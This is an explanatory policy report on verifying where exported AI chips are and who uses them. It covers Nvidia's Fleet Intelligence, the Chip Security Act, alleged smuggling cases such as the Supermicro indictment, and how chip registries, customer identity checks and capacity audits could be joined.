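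On 30 November 2026, shortly before Jensen Huang testified in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States, often called neoclouds, to use Fleet Intelligence to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to "some" such companies, whereas TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* mentions no exceptions. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there. It gave no deadline and, as TechRadar points out, no penalty for companies that refuse, though the most obvious way to enforce the requirement is to stop selling to them.

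Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. That estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from the schemes that investigators have found. The chips that Fleet Intelligence covers are unlikely to show signs of past smuggling, because most belong to operators that chose to install the software, and an operator that had sold its chips would have been unlikely to volunteer.

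### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can change its own requirements at any time, but the Chip Security Act would make checks on exported chips a legal requirement in the US. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

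The committee's text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. According to CSIS, the bill covers the high-performance chips in two categories of the US control list, 3A090 and 4A090. As worded, the requirement applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, so it would not obviously reach chips that are already in foreign data centres and stay there.

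The bill doesn't prescribe one technology. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three acceptable methods:

- someone inspects the data centre;
- the company states formally where its chips are;
- the chip answers timed signals.

Newsroom America calls the company's statement an "attestation", but it involves no cryptography. The statement alone would add little, because a front company that lies to a chip seller would presumably lie on this form too, though a false statement might make the company easier to prosecute. The Commerce Department would choose among the methods, so the law's strength would depend heavily on that choice.

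The bill calls its inspections "periodic". Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, points out that an operator that knows when inspectors will come can prepare, for example by borrowing chips or moving incriminating equipment off the site. She argues that visits should come at random times or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections do. The Commerce Department could still do this, since "periodic" doesn't rule it out.

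Within the same year, the Department would also have to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip is where it should be. The rule would cover signs of tampering, including attempts to fake a signal. It suits delay measurement well, because a slow response fails to confirm a chip's location but doesn't prove smuggling. But it could produce many reports. If 1% of a million chips failed a monthly check for innocent reasons, BIS would receive 10,000 reports a month, unless operators resolved most of the failures first.

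The Department would also study stronger mechanisms for later chips. Its assessment would be due two years after enactment, and it could then take up to two more years to require them. If the bill had become law in December 2026, the basic requirement would have been due by December 2027 and the stronger one, if the Department chose to impose it, by about December 2030. The May 2025 bill had set a 180-day deadline for the basic requirement and made the stronger one compulsory.

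Supporters sought to pass the Chip Security Act through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress almost always passes that bill. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 18 November, Rehman wrote that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was expected in December. Eastland reported in early December that the leaders had agreed to attach the bill. None of these duties is in force until Congress passes the package.

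### Inspectors or signals?

CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen have made the most detailed comparison of the available methods. They looked at five kinds: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, who interviewed Feldgoise, only visits and geolocation by timed signals met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough. A video, for example, shows only what the person with the camera wants to show. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS guide for policymakers, gives video a somewhat better assessment and includes it among the methods that a government could introduce in about a year.

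The CSET team simulated more than ten million scenarios, estimating what visits and signals would cost in each and how many diverted chips each method would find. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signals in any scenario. The result still depends on the simulation's assumptions, and nobody knows the true rate of smuggling, but because it held in every scenario, it at least doesn't depend on one doubtful number.

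Some rough arithmetic shows why. IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or

$$\$2.5 \text{ million to } \$12.5 \text{ million a year.}$$

It estimated that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. If the system covered a million chips, the servers would cost between $2.50 and $12.50 per chip per year, however often the verifier sent a signal. Renting existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, might cost less. Inspecting all million chips in person once a year would take 1,000 inspectors, at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year. If each inspector cost $200,000 a year with travel, a figure assumed here only for scale, the inspections would cost $200 million, or $200 per chip. Inspecting a random tenth of the chips each year would cost $20 million, which is still more than the servers.

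These figures don't include the people who would investigate failed checks, and they assume that chips are switched on and connected. Inspectors can also check chips in storage, which can't answer a signal. CSET therefore recommends visits as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. If signals clear 98% of a million chips, inspectors can focus on the remaining 20,000.

### Is it feasible?

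The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full technical review before any legislation.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November 2026. He said Nvidia representatives told him during technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it, and Foster wants the bill to pass. His account is therefore weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia will require its customers to prove where their chips are, which makes it hard for the company to maintain that such proof is impossible.

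The word "untested" is more accurate. Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 chips, but mainly for customers who have no reason to falsify its data. A fair test would give a skilled team some chips, a budget and several months to make a chip in one country appear to be in another. We can't infer much about the result of such a test from the H100 demonstration or Nvidia's coverage figure. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues for going ahead with an imperfect system because BIS has few investigators and the system would help it decide where to send them. This is persuasive as long as BIS treats a passed check as only one piece of evidence. If officials stopped inspecting sites that passed, a smuggler who could fake the signal would be less likely to be caught than before.

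The two sides also disagree about how long the change would take. Critics said a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years, so a deadline of 180 days was unrealistic. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, replied that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the chips already contain the necessary key. Only the firmware would have to change, and IAPS thought that could take as little as six months. Petrie's argument is strong for recent Nvidia chips, but it doesn't cover old chips without such a key or chips from other makers. The one-year deadline in the committee's version gives the Department somewhat more time to deal with those.

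Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The first objection exaggerates what the bill asks for, because a weekly or monthly check would be enough to notice that a chip had left the country. The second is correct, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 deals with users by means other than location tracking.

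### The dispute over backdoors

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors (hidden ways to get into a system or control it) or kill switches (which let someone disable a device remotely), and said it opposes both.

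A verifier can check a chip's location without being able to shut it down remotely. To measure delay, the verifier only needs the chip to sign a random number, which reveals nothing about the data the chip is processing and gives the verifier no power to stop the chip. Fleet Intelligence also has no function for disabling a chip, according to Jacobs. If Nvidia saw one of its chips in a forbidden country, it could tell the authorities but not switch the chip off.

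The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) Supporters say that the bill rules out these mechanisms, which worry foreign customers, and the Center for AI Safety describes the clause as a prohibition. But the quoted words only prevent the bill from being read as a requirement, so they would not stop a company from building such a mechanism voluntarily or a later law from requiring one.

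The commercial argument is harder to settle. Transformer reports a fear that foreign customers would distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, leaving the United States with less control than it has now. The Center for AI Safety expects the opposite. It argues that BIS must currently either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. It says location checks would let BIS approve more sales safely. Which effect would be larger probably depends on how far behind Huawei's chips remain and whether buyers believe what Nvidia says about its own chips.

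Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent is open source, so operators can read its code and monitor what it collects and sends. The code doesn't show what the chip's firmware can do, and Nvidia writes and signs that firmware too. Operators who fear a hidden command in a firmware update have the same reason to worry with or without a location check. But the check does add another program that communicates with the outside world from inside the data centre, which Tech Policy Press rightly counts as an additional security risk.

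## Where does hardware tracking fail on its own?

Until someone installs a server and switches it on, its record depends on people who read labels, sign delivery papers and inspect warehouses, and some of them may be lying. After installation, the record may be accurate but still leave out the person who matters most, the one using the chip from another country.

### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds Nvidia chips into servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun worked with them as an outside broker. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to send servers containing B200s, H100s and H200s to China without a licence.

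According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls "Company-1", order the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. A chip registry would have correctly recorded every step up to the delivery to Company-1 but missed the shipment to China.

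Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department uses this figure for total sales to Company-1, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The Wire China calculates that Company-1 accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned over the two years. At least $510 million worth of the servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, the price the Chinese appliance company paid, that would be about 1,275 servers with 10,200 chips. If the chips were all H100s, their combined TPP would be 163 million, more than 13 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

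To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines, where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Some were in a rented warehouse during Supermicro's August 2025 audit. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back into Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. The Justice Department's announcement gives no count of the servers shown on either visit.

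Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that the stickers came from the real servers. If so, every number an inspector scanned would have matched Supermicro's sales records. Opening the boxes and comparing serial numbers might have settled the question of Megaspeed's stock, but here it would have made the false record look more credible.

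The inspectors needed to switch some of the servers on. A replica can't start, let alone sign a random number with an Nvidia key, so if every server in the warehouse was a dummy, testing one would have been enough. If only a tenth were dummies, an inspector who tested *n* servers chosen at random would find at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

which passes 95% at 29 servers. This is practical, but it takes preparation. An eight-chip server can draw 10 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary socket supplies, so the inspector might have to take the chosen machines to a data centre and keep them in sight on the way.

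A registry that requires both seller and buyer to confirm each sale wouldn't have helped much, because prosecutors allege that people on both sides worked together. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly helped Company-1 manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had room for all its servers.

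### What an identity check could have found

A seller that checked Company-1's name and registration papers would probably have learned little. According to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, identified the company as OBON Corp, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative. Bloomberg also reported that Alibaba was among the final customers. Alibaba said it has no business ties with Supermicro or OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reuters could not immediately reach OBON. If Bloomberg is right about the company, a seller that traced its owners might have found a Thai buyer with a plausible reason to want AI servers.

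Information about Company-1's business would have been more useful. At the same assumed price, $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers, which would draw about 64 megawatts before cooling. A company that really ran them would have a very large electricity bill, and either very large AI projects of its own or tenants who paid for the capacity. Supermicro could have asked for the tenants' names and a sample of their invoices, and checked both with the tenants. It could also have asked the landlords whether the leases were genuine. Bank records might have shown where Company-1 got the money, although a middleman could have obscured the source. The results of all these checks would have had to go to someone who didn't report to Liaw or Chang.

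Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, and the court expects to sentence him on 8 September 2027. His plea makes the central story more credible but doesn't prove Liaw's part in it. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that he denies the charges. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) points out that the company is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the accused had deceived the company too, and Supermicro has cut ties with all three.

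### The Taiwan indictments

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, brought a separate case on 24 August 2026. It also concerns Supermicro servers, this time with Nvidia B300s, but it has different defendants and involves far less hardware. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the alleged routes:

| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 |
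| Directly to China | 16 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to China | 8 |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 |

If each of the 74 servers that reached China held eight B300s, each with a TPP of roughly 36,000, the servers' total TPP would be about 21 million. Even this fairly small case would exceed the threshold in the US remote-access rule.

The nine defendants include two people from Supermicro and one from Nvidia. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts only eight, apparently because only eight are charged over the smuggling itself, with breach of trust and forging documents. CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* explains that breaking US export controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to rely on other laws. They want sentences of up to five years for seven defendants and more lenient ones for two who confessed.

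According to the prosecutors, company staff must visit any customer that orders more than eight high-end servers. The shipment through Japan contained exactly eight, which may be a coincidence. It went through a Japanese company that some of the defendants had set up, and some allegedly created fake websites. A compliance officer who only looked up the customer online would have found what the defendants wanted them to find. The company's registration date and founders' names would have been harder to explain, especially if someone had compared the founders' names with those of the people arranging the sale, though that comparison fails if the founders use stand-ins.

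Prosecutors allege that the Nvidia manager authorised the release of the B300s. An identity check has little value if the person who receives its results wants the sale to go through, so someone with no stake in the sale has to make the decision. Bloomberg could not reach the manager, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia or Supermicro of wrongdoing. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations, and Supermicro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

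### Chips that don't answer

Smugglers don't always need dummies or forged papers, because a record that nobody updates after delivery still shows the last known location. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), Gigabyte said at a press conference that it had sent the server to Malaysia. Gigabyte's shipping record may well be correct, but it doesn't show the server's later move to Shanghai.

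Regular signature requests would turn this kind of gap into a warning, since a chip that someone has taken away may stop responding. But many chips that are still with their rightful owners don't respond either. Spares sit in storage, broken machines wait for repair, and some banks, hospitals and defence contractors keep their most sensitive computers off the internet.

Suppose a verifier checks a million chips every month and 20,000 fail to answer, of which 1,000 are in the hands of smugglers. Only one silent chip in 20 is then a real case of diversion. But silence becomes more informative the longer it lasts. If nine in ten of the honest chips that are still silent come back each month, and none of the diverted ones do, the numbers change as follows:

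| | Honest and silent | Diverted and silent | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 19,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| One month later | 1,900 | 1,000 | 34% |
| Two months later | 190 | 1,000 | 84% |

The figures are invented, and real ones would probably be worse, because a chip on a permanently isolated network never reconnects. Inspectors would have to visit those sites separately. A two-month wait also gives a shell company plenty of time to close.

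When chips stop reporting, knowing who holds them can speed up the investigation. If a 50-year-old hospital holds 40 of the silent chips and a trading company founded in the spring holds 800, an investigator knows to call the trading company first. If the holder is a cloud company, its billing records can also show whether tenants are still paying for the machines. But a company that uses its own chips on an isolated network has no tenants, and knowing who owns the company doesn't show whether the chips are still there.

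Nvidia chips older than the H100's generation lack GPU attestation, so an A100 can report its serial number but can't prove it with a signature, even when it is online. The roughly 400 A100s in the Florida indictment have a combined TPP of about two million, which is below the remote-access threshold but still enough for a useful cluster. Sales records can identify the first buyer of such chips, and a cloud company's bills will show a tenant who rents them, but neither can identify a later owner who bought them informally and runs them in private.

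Attestation also needs the cooperation of the chip's maker. An American registry could ask AMD to take part, but it can't expect Huawei to do so. An identity record works better here because a provider can add up a customer's use of all brands of chip. It still misses a Chinese developer that rents Huawei chips from a Chinese cloud company, unless that company agrees to share its records.

### Chips in the right place with a restricted user

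Indosat bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, and even a perfectly accurate hardware record would not have raised an alarm. The record would correctly list Indosat as the holder and Indonesia as the location. Each chip would sign its random numbers correctly and answer a nearby server in time. Monitoring software might show that the chips were busy, but it would not show that a Shanghai company was using them.

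Other Chinese companies have made similar arrangements. Aolani Cloud was reported to be acquiring about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia for ByteDance. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described an unnamed Chinese company that had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Four of its engineers had flown there from Beijing in March with suitcases full of hard drives, loaded their training data on to the servers, and planned to take the finished model home.

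These clusters differ greatly in size, but all of them exceed the 12 million TPP threshold:

| User | Country | Reported hardware | Approximate TPP | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company | Malaysia | 300 servers | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The table uses a TPP of 36,000 for a Blackwell chip and assumes that the unnamed company's servers each held eight H100s.

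As far as public facts show, such rentals were lawful until the remote-access rule of November 2026 required licences for those above its threshold. Even before then, a provider could break the rules if it knew that a customer was working on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and a false statement to a chip supplier about the end user might itself be an offence.

The identity information needed to detect these users varies. The name on the contract would be enough to identify ByteDance. In the INF Tech case, the names of the two buyers, Aivres and Indosat, would not have revealed the Chinese user, but Indosat knew whom it was buying the chips for. A supplier could have found out by asking for the name of every large tenant.

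The company with the suitcases would have been much harder to identify. According to the *Journal*, it had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When scrutiny there increased, the data centre asked it to use a Malaysian company instead, so it registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The tenant's name, address and directors would all have looked local. To identify the company behind it, a provider would have had to trace the offshore company to its ultimate parent or find out who was paying.

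One check that Egan and Heim suggest, monitoring the tenant's network traffic, could also have missed the link with China because the training data arrived by plane. The data centre's visitor records might have been more useful.

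## How can the two records be joined in one scheme?

To find out which company used a particular chip and where, someone has to connect the two records hour by hour.

### From a chip to an ultimate parent

A full trace links a chip's identifier to the data centre, the operator, the tenant, the tenant's ultimate parent and the hours of use. A chip registry links the chip to a server, the server to a data centre and the data centre to its operator. An identity check links the tenant's account to a company and the company to its ultimate parent. But neither record shows which server the tenant used.

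That information is in the operator's allocation log, where the operator's software records which server it assigned to which account and for how long. Providers don't publish exactly how they do this, but Heim and colleagues point out that every provider must have internal systems that track these assignments accurately.

Suppose the Dutch company with a holding company in Cyprus and an ultimate parent in Shanghai rents 1,000 H100s in Johor for all of April. The registry lists one of these chips in server 118, in a Malaysian operator's data centre. The allocation log assigns server 118 to account 5520 for all 720 hours of the month. The identity record names the Dutch company as the account holder and the Shanghai company as its ultimate parent. An investigator can use these records to trace the chip to the Shanghai company, or start with that company and add up all the chips its subsidiaries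 rent.

Adding up by parent also reveals work split between providers, even if a different subsidiary signs each contract.

A company's name may be abbreviated in one record and written in full in another, which can prevent the two from being linked. Banks have the same problem. *Streamlining KYC* (2025), a Trade Digitalisation Taskforce report on identity checks in British finance, recommends using the Legal Entity Identifier, an international standard code for companies. If chip registries and computing providers both used this code, a computer could match their entries. A shell company can get a code too, so a match shows only that two entries refer to the same company.

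When a customer rents through a reseller, the operator's log contains only the reseller's account, so the reseller needs its own log with the same server numbers. An operator that uses its own chips should list itself as a tenant. Heim and colleagues want the same rule for AI companies with data centres, so that a company can't avoid the duties by calling its use internal.

Once someone has joined the records, there are four possible results:

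| Identity record | Hardware record | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Nothing to follow up, if the hours also add up |
| Clean | Problem | The customer looks lawful, but chips are missing, silent or in the wrong place |
| Problem | Clean | The chips are in the right place, but the tenant is restricted or unidentified |
| Problem | Problem | Possibly a front company with diverted chips, so investigate it first |

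"Clean" only means that nobody has found a discrepancy. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, Company-1 had a plausible name and a warehouse full of dummy servers with correct serial numbers. But those servers could not have done any work for a tenant, so checking the hours would have been more likely to expose them.

### A capacity check

Take a data centre with 4,000 registered H100s. In 30 days they can supply

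$$4{,}000 \times 24 \times 30 = 2{,}880{,}000 \text{ chip-hours.}$$

Suppose the operator billed its tenants for 2,100,000 chip-hours and reported another 200,000 as idle. That leaves 580,000 to explain. One chip running all month uses 720 hours, so the gap equals

$$\frac{580{,}000}{720} \approx 806 \text{ chips,}$$

or about 12.9 million TPP. This is a fifth of the data centre's capacity and slightly above the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

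Avellar proposes a related audit, in which a cloud provider adds up each customer's use and compares the sum with the total hours it billed. This comparison would catch billing mistakes but miss the 580,000 hours here, because the operator never billed anyone for them. To find them, the auditor needs the chip count from the hardware record.

The figure of 806 chips is an average over the month. A hidden tenant could instead have used all 4,000 chips for six days, with a combined performance of 64 million TPP. For this kind of reason, Heim and colleagues recommend estimating both the total number of operations and the rate. The auditor therefore needs to know which days the unexplained hours fell on.

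There are many innocent explanations, and the operator should have evidence for each:

| Explanation | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Some chips arrived during the month | Delivery papers and the date on which each server first ran |
| Chips were broken | Repair records and the manufacturer's receipts for returned parts |
| The operator used the chips itself | Job logs and the names of the staff who ran the jobs |
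| Tenants had free trials or credits | The allocation log and confirmation from the tenants |
| The bill for a contract comes later | The contract and the next month's invoices |
| A reseller reported only the hours it had sold on | The operator's contract with the reseller and the reseller's own log |
| More chips were idle than the operator reported | Electricity readings for the servers concerned |

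The auditor can also check whether an explanation accounts for enough chip-hours. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 4,000 chips would replace 18 a year. Even at 9% a year, the upper estimate from Meta's training run, it would replace 30 a month. If all 30 were out of use for the whole month, repairs would account for only 21,600 chip-hours.

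Suppose instead that 600 of the chips only started running halfway through the month, which accounts for 216,000 hours. Repairs account for another 20,000 and the operator's own research for 250,000. That leaves 94,000 hours, equal to about 131 chips or 2.1 million TPP. The auditor might reasonably wait a month to see whether the gap closes, but if it stays at about 131 chips, someone should go and look for them.

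If the innocent explanations fail, a hidden tenant may be using the chips, or the chips may be gone. Electricity use can help distinguish the two, because the 806 chips would draw about one megawatt if they were busy and nothing if they were missing. One meter for the whole building might not show the difference, since power use also varies with the workload and the weather. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest putting meters on the units that supply power to individual servers. This data centre would need about 500 meters, but the auditor could then see if a server was busy on a day when the log listed it as unassigned. If chips seem to be missing, the next step is to request a signature from each one or visit the site.

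An operator can also hide the gap by falsifying its records. It could report a hidden tenant's hours as idle, but meter readings would show that the chips were in use. Or it could invent invoices to a friendly company, and the auditor would then have to ask that company how it used and paid for 580,000 chip-hours.

### Design choices and their costs

The first choice is the size at which duties begin. Lowering the threshold leaves less room for splitting but brings in more small customers. Baker and colleagues note that a company could also combine two kinds of evasion. With a limit of 12 million TPP, it might hide 7 million in a known data centre and another 7 million in a secret one, exceeding the limit in total but not at either site. They suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit, which here would be 6 million TPP, or 375 H100s. A larger number of honest companies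 would then have to keep records.

A customer could also train part of a model with one provider and then move to the next. Each provider would see a low total number of operations, but the rate would still be high enough to notice, so Heim and colleagues want providers to monitor both the total and the rate. Avellar suggests reviewing thresholds periodically or tying them to a known quantity, such as the amount of compute the industry produces each year. This would stop the scheme from eventually covering every customer. But if the threshold rises with production while algorithms become more efficient, a customer just below it could train a more capable model every year.

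The scheme's designers must also choose who supplies each record. If the operator provides the list of chips, the bills and the idle hours, it can make them agree before sending them. Heim and colleagues consider billing data very difficult or impossible for customers to alter, whereas customers can fake much of their personal and company information. Billing data therefore protects well against a dishonest tenant, but not against a dishonest operator, which writes the bills. A stronger scheme would take the list of chips from the server maker and the chips' own signatures, confirm the hours with the tenants, and get the electricity readings from the power company. But each extra source costs money and gives someone else a view of the operator's business.

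In Avellar's audit, the cloud provider compiles the logs, does the calculation, and reports to BIS or an auditor. Avellar acknowledges that most of the methods in the paper depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip owner. BIS could accredit independent auditors to reduce this dependence, but no accreditation system exists. If BIS also assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a common fee, it would be harder to arrange a "friendly" auditor, as prosecutors allege one of the Supermicro defendants did for Company-1.

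Records also need regular updates. Avellar proposes reports twice a year, which would keep costs down but might be too slow. Over 182 days, the 4,000 chips can supply about 17.5 million chip-hours. If an operator hid 580,000 of them in one month, the gap would be 20% of that month's capacity but only 3.3% of the half-year's, and ordinary errors could easily hide the smaller percentage. Baker and colleagues estimate that costs rise roughly in proportion to how often checks are made, and that past some point more frequent checks add little because officials need days to respond anyway. Monthly reports of hours seem reasonable, since most providers already prepare monthly bills.

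The scheme's designers also have to decide what happens after a mismatch. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe responses for international agreements, and most of them would work here:

1. ask for clarification;
2. investigate the particular site or company;
3. demand access to information that would normally stay private;
4. pause the chips while the investigation continues;
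5. impose a partial penalty.

The keeper of the records might give the operator two weeks to reply about the 580,000 hours and then send an inspector. A pause should be rare because it is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in one calculation, shutting down 4,000 H100s costs $192,000 a day. Baker and colleagues include partial penalties so that a company can't get away with many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one.

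Avellar describes another way to check for missing chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and tell the holder to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A holder that had smuggled the chips to another country would have trouble getting them back in time. BIS could lend replacements so that the data centre loses little capacity. Embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, and the test would be practical only for a small sample.

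It may be unclear whether the cloud provider or the tenant is to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations, because a provider should normally notice one before an outside inspector does. Suspicion falls mainly on the tenant if the provider reports the violation, but the provider may be complicit if it fails to report one it could hardly have missed.

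The last choice is how to deal with older chips. Replacing them with more secure ones would be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They think inspectors could instead verify the owners and locations of many existing chips. The registry could grade the evidence for each entry, so that an A100 an inspector had seen running would rank above one known only from an old invoice.

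A government could encourage owners to come forward by promising not to punish late registration. Some owners who had bought smuggled chips would escape a penalty, but without the promise they would probably leave the chips off the register. The capacity check works for old chips too, because bills and electricity meters don't depend on a key inside the chip. The auditor has to count the hours for each chip model separately or convert them to a common unit. One A100-hour equals about 0.3 H100-hours in TPP.

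### Who should keep the records?

The chip manufacturer could start soonest. Nvidia knows which chips it has made, issues the certificates for their keys and already runs Fleet Intelligence. But it generally doesn't know who an operator's tenants are, and operators would have good reason not to tell it. Google and Amazon rent out Nvidia chips and also design competing ones, so they are unlikely to want to give Nvidia a list of their best customers. Nvidia also has a financial interest in keeping large buyers. In the Megaspeed case, Bloomberg found that the company's inventory figures had left out 50,000 chips. If manufacturers ran the scheme, AMD and every other maker would also each need a separate system, or the competitors would have to agree to share one.

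A government has more power to make companies cooperate. Avellar proposes an online platform, run by BIS, where exporters would upload an identity report for each relevant customer. Each report would give a customer number, the addresses of the customer's facilities and any licence numbers. The platform would compare these reports with export licences, shipment records and counts of serial numbers. It would flag any customer that had passed the threshold without an identity report, and any report that gave the wrong facility. BIS officers would review the serious cases. This would join much of the two records before a sale, but BIS would also need the cloud providers' reports of hours to cover tenants.

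BIS may not have the capacity to run such a platform well. Avellar describes the agency's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and doubts that the $450 million requested for the 2027 fiscal year would fully solve the problem. A Malaysian operator would have to give a foreign government a list of its customers, which local law might not allow. If all the data were in one database, a single break-in could expose all of it.

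In a third arrangement, the manufacturer keeps the list of chips, the providers keep their customers' details, and a separate body compares them. There are similar plans in finance. The Trade Digitalisation Taskforce wants an identity-check service that answers requests for data instead of collecting everything in one place. *Project Tamga* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, is exploring how to verify licences across borders without creating new registries. Neither project deals with chips, but in both, companies in different countries hold records that somebody else needs to check.

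In the simplest method, each provider would replace the name of a tenant's ultimate parent with a code and send the code and the number of chips to the matching body. If the total for one code passed the threshold, the matching body would ask the providers for the name. The providers would need to include a secret key when calculating the code, or use private set intersection. If they scrambled the Legal Entity Identifier with only a public formula, anyone could apply the formula to every known identifier and look up the result.

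Providers can add up their figures without showing their individual counts to anyone. For example, three providers that each rent 400 chips to the same parent company can learn that it rents 1,200 in total.

1. The first provider splits its figure of 400 into three parts that look random, such as 913, −286 and −227.
2. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others, and they do the same with their own figures.
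3. Each provider adds up the three parts it now holds and publishes only that sum.
4. The three sums add up to the true total, here 1,200 chips.

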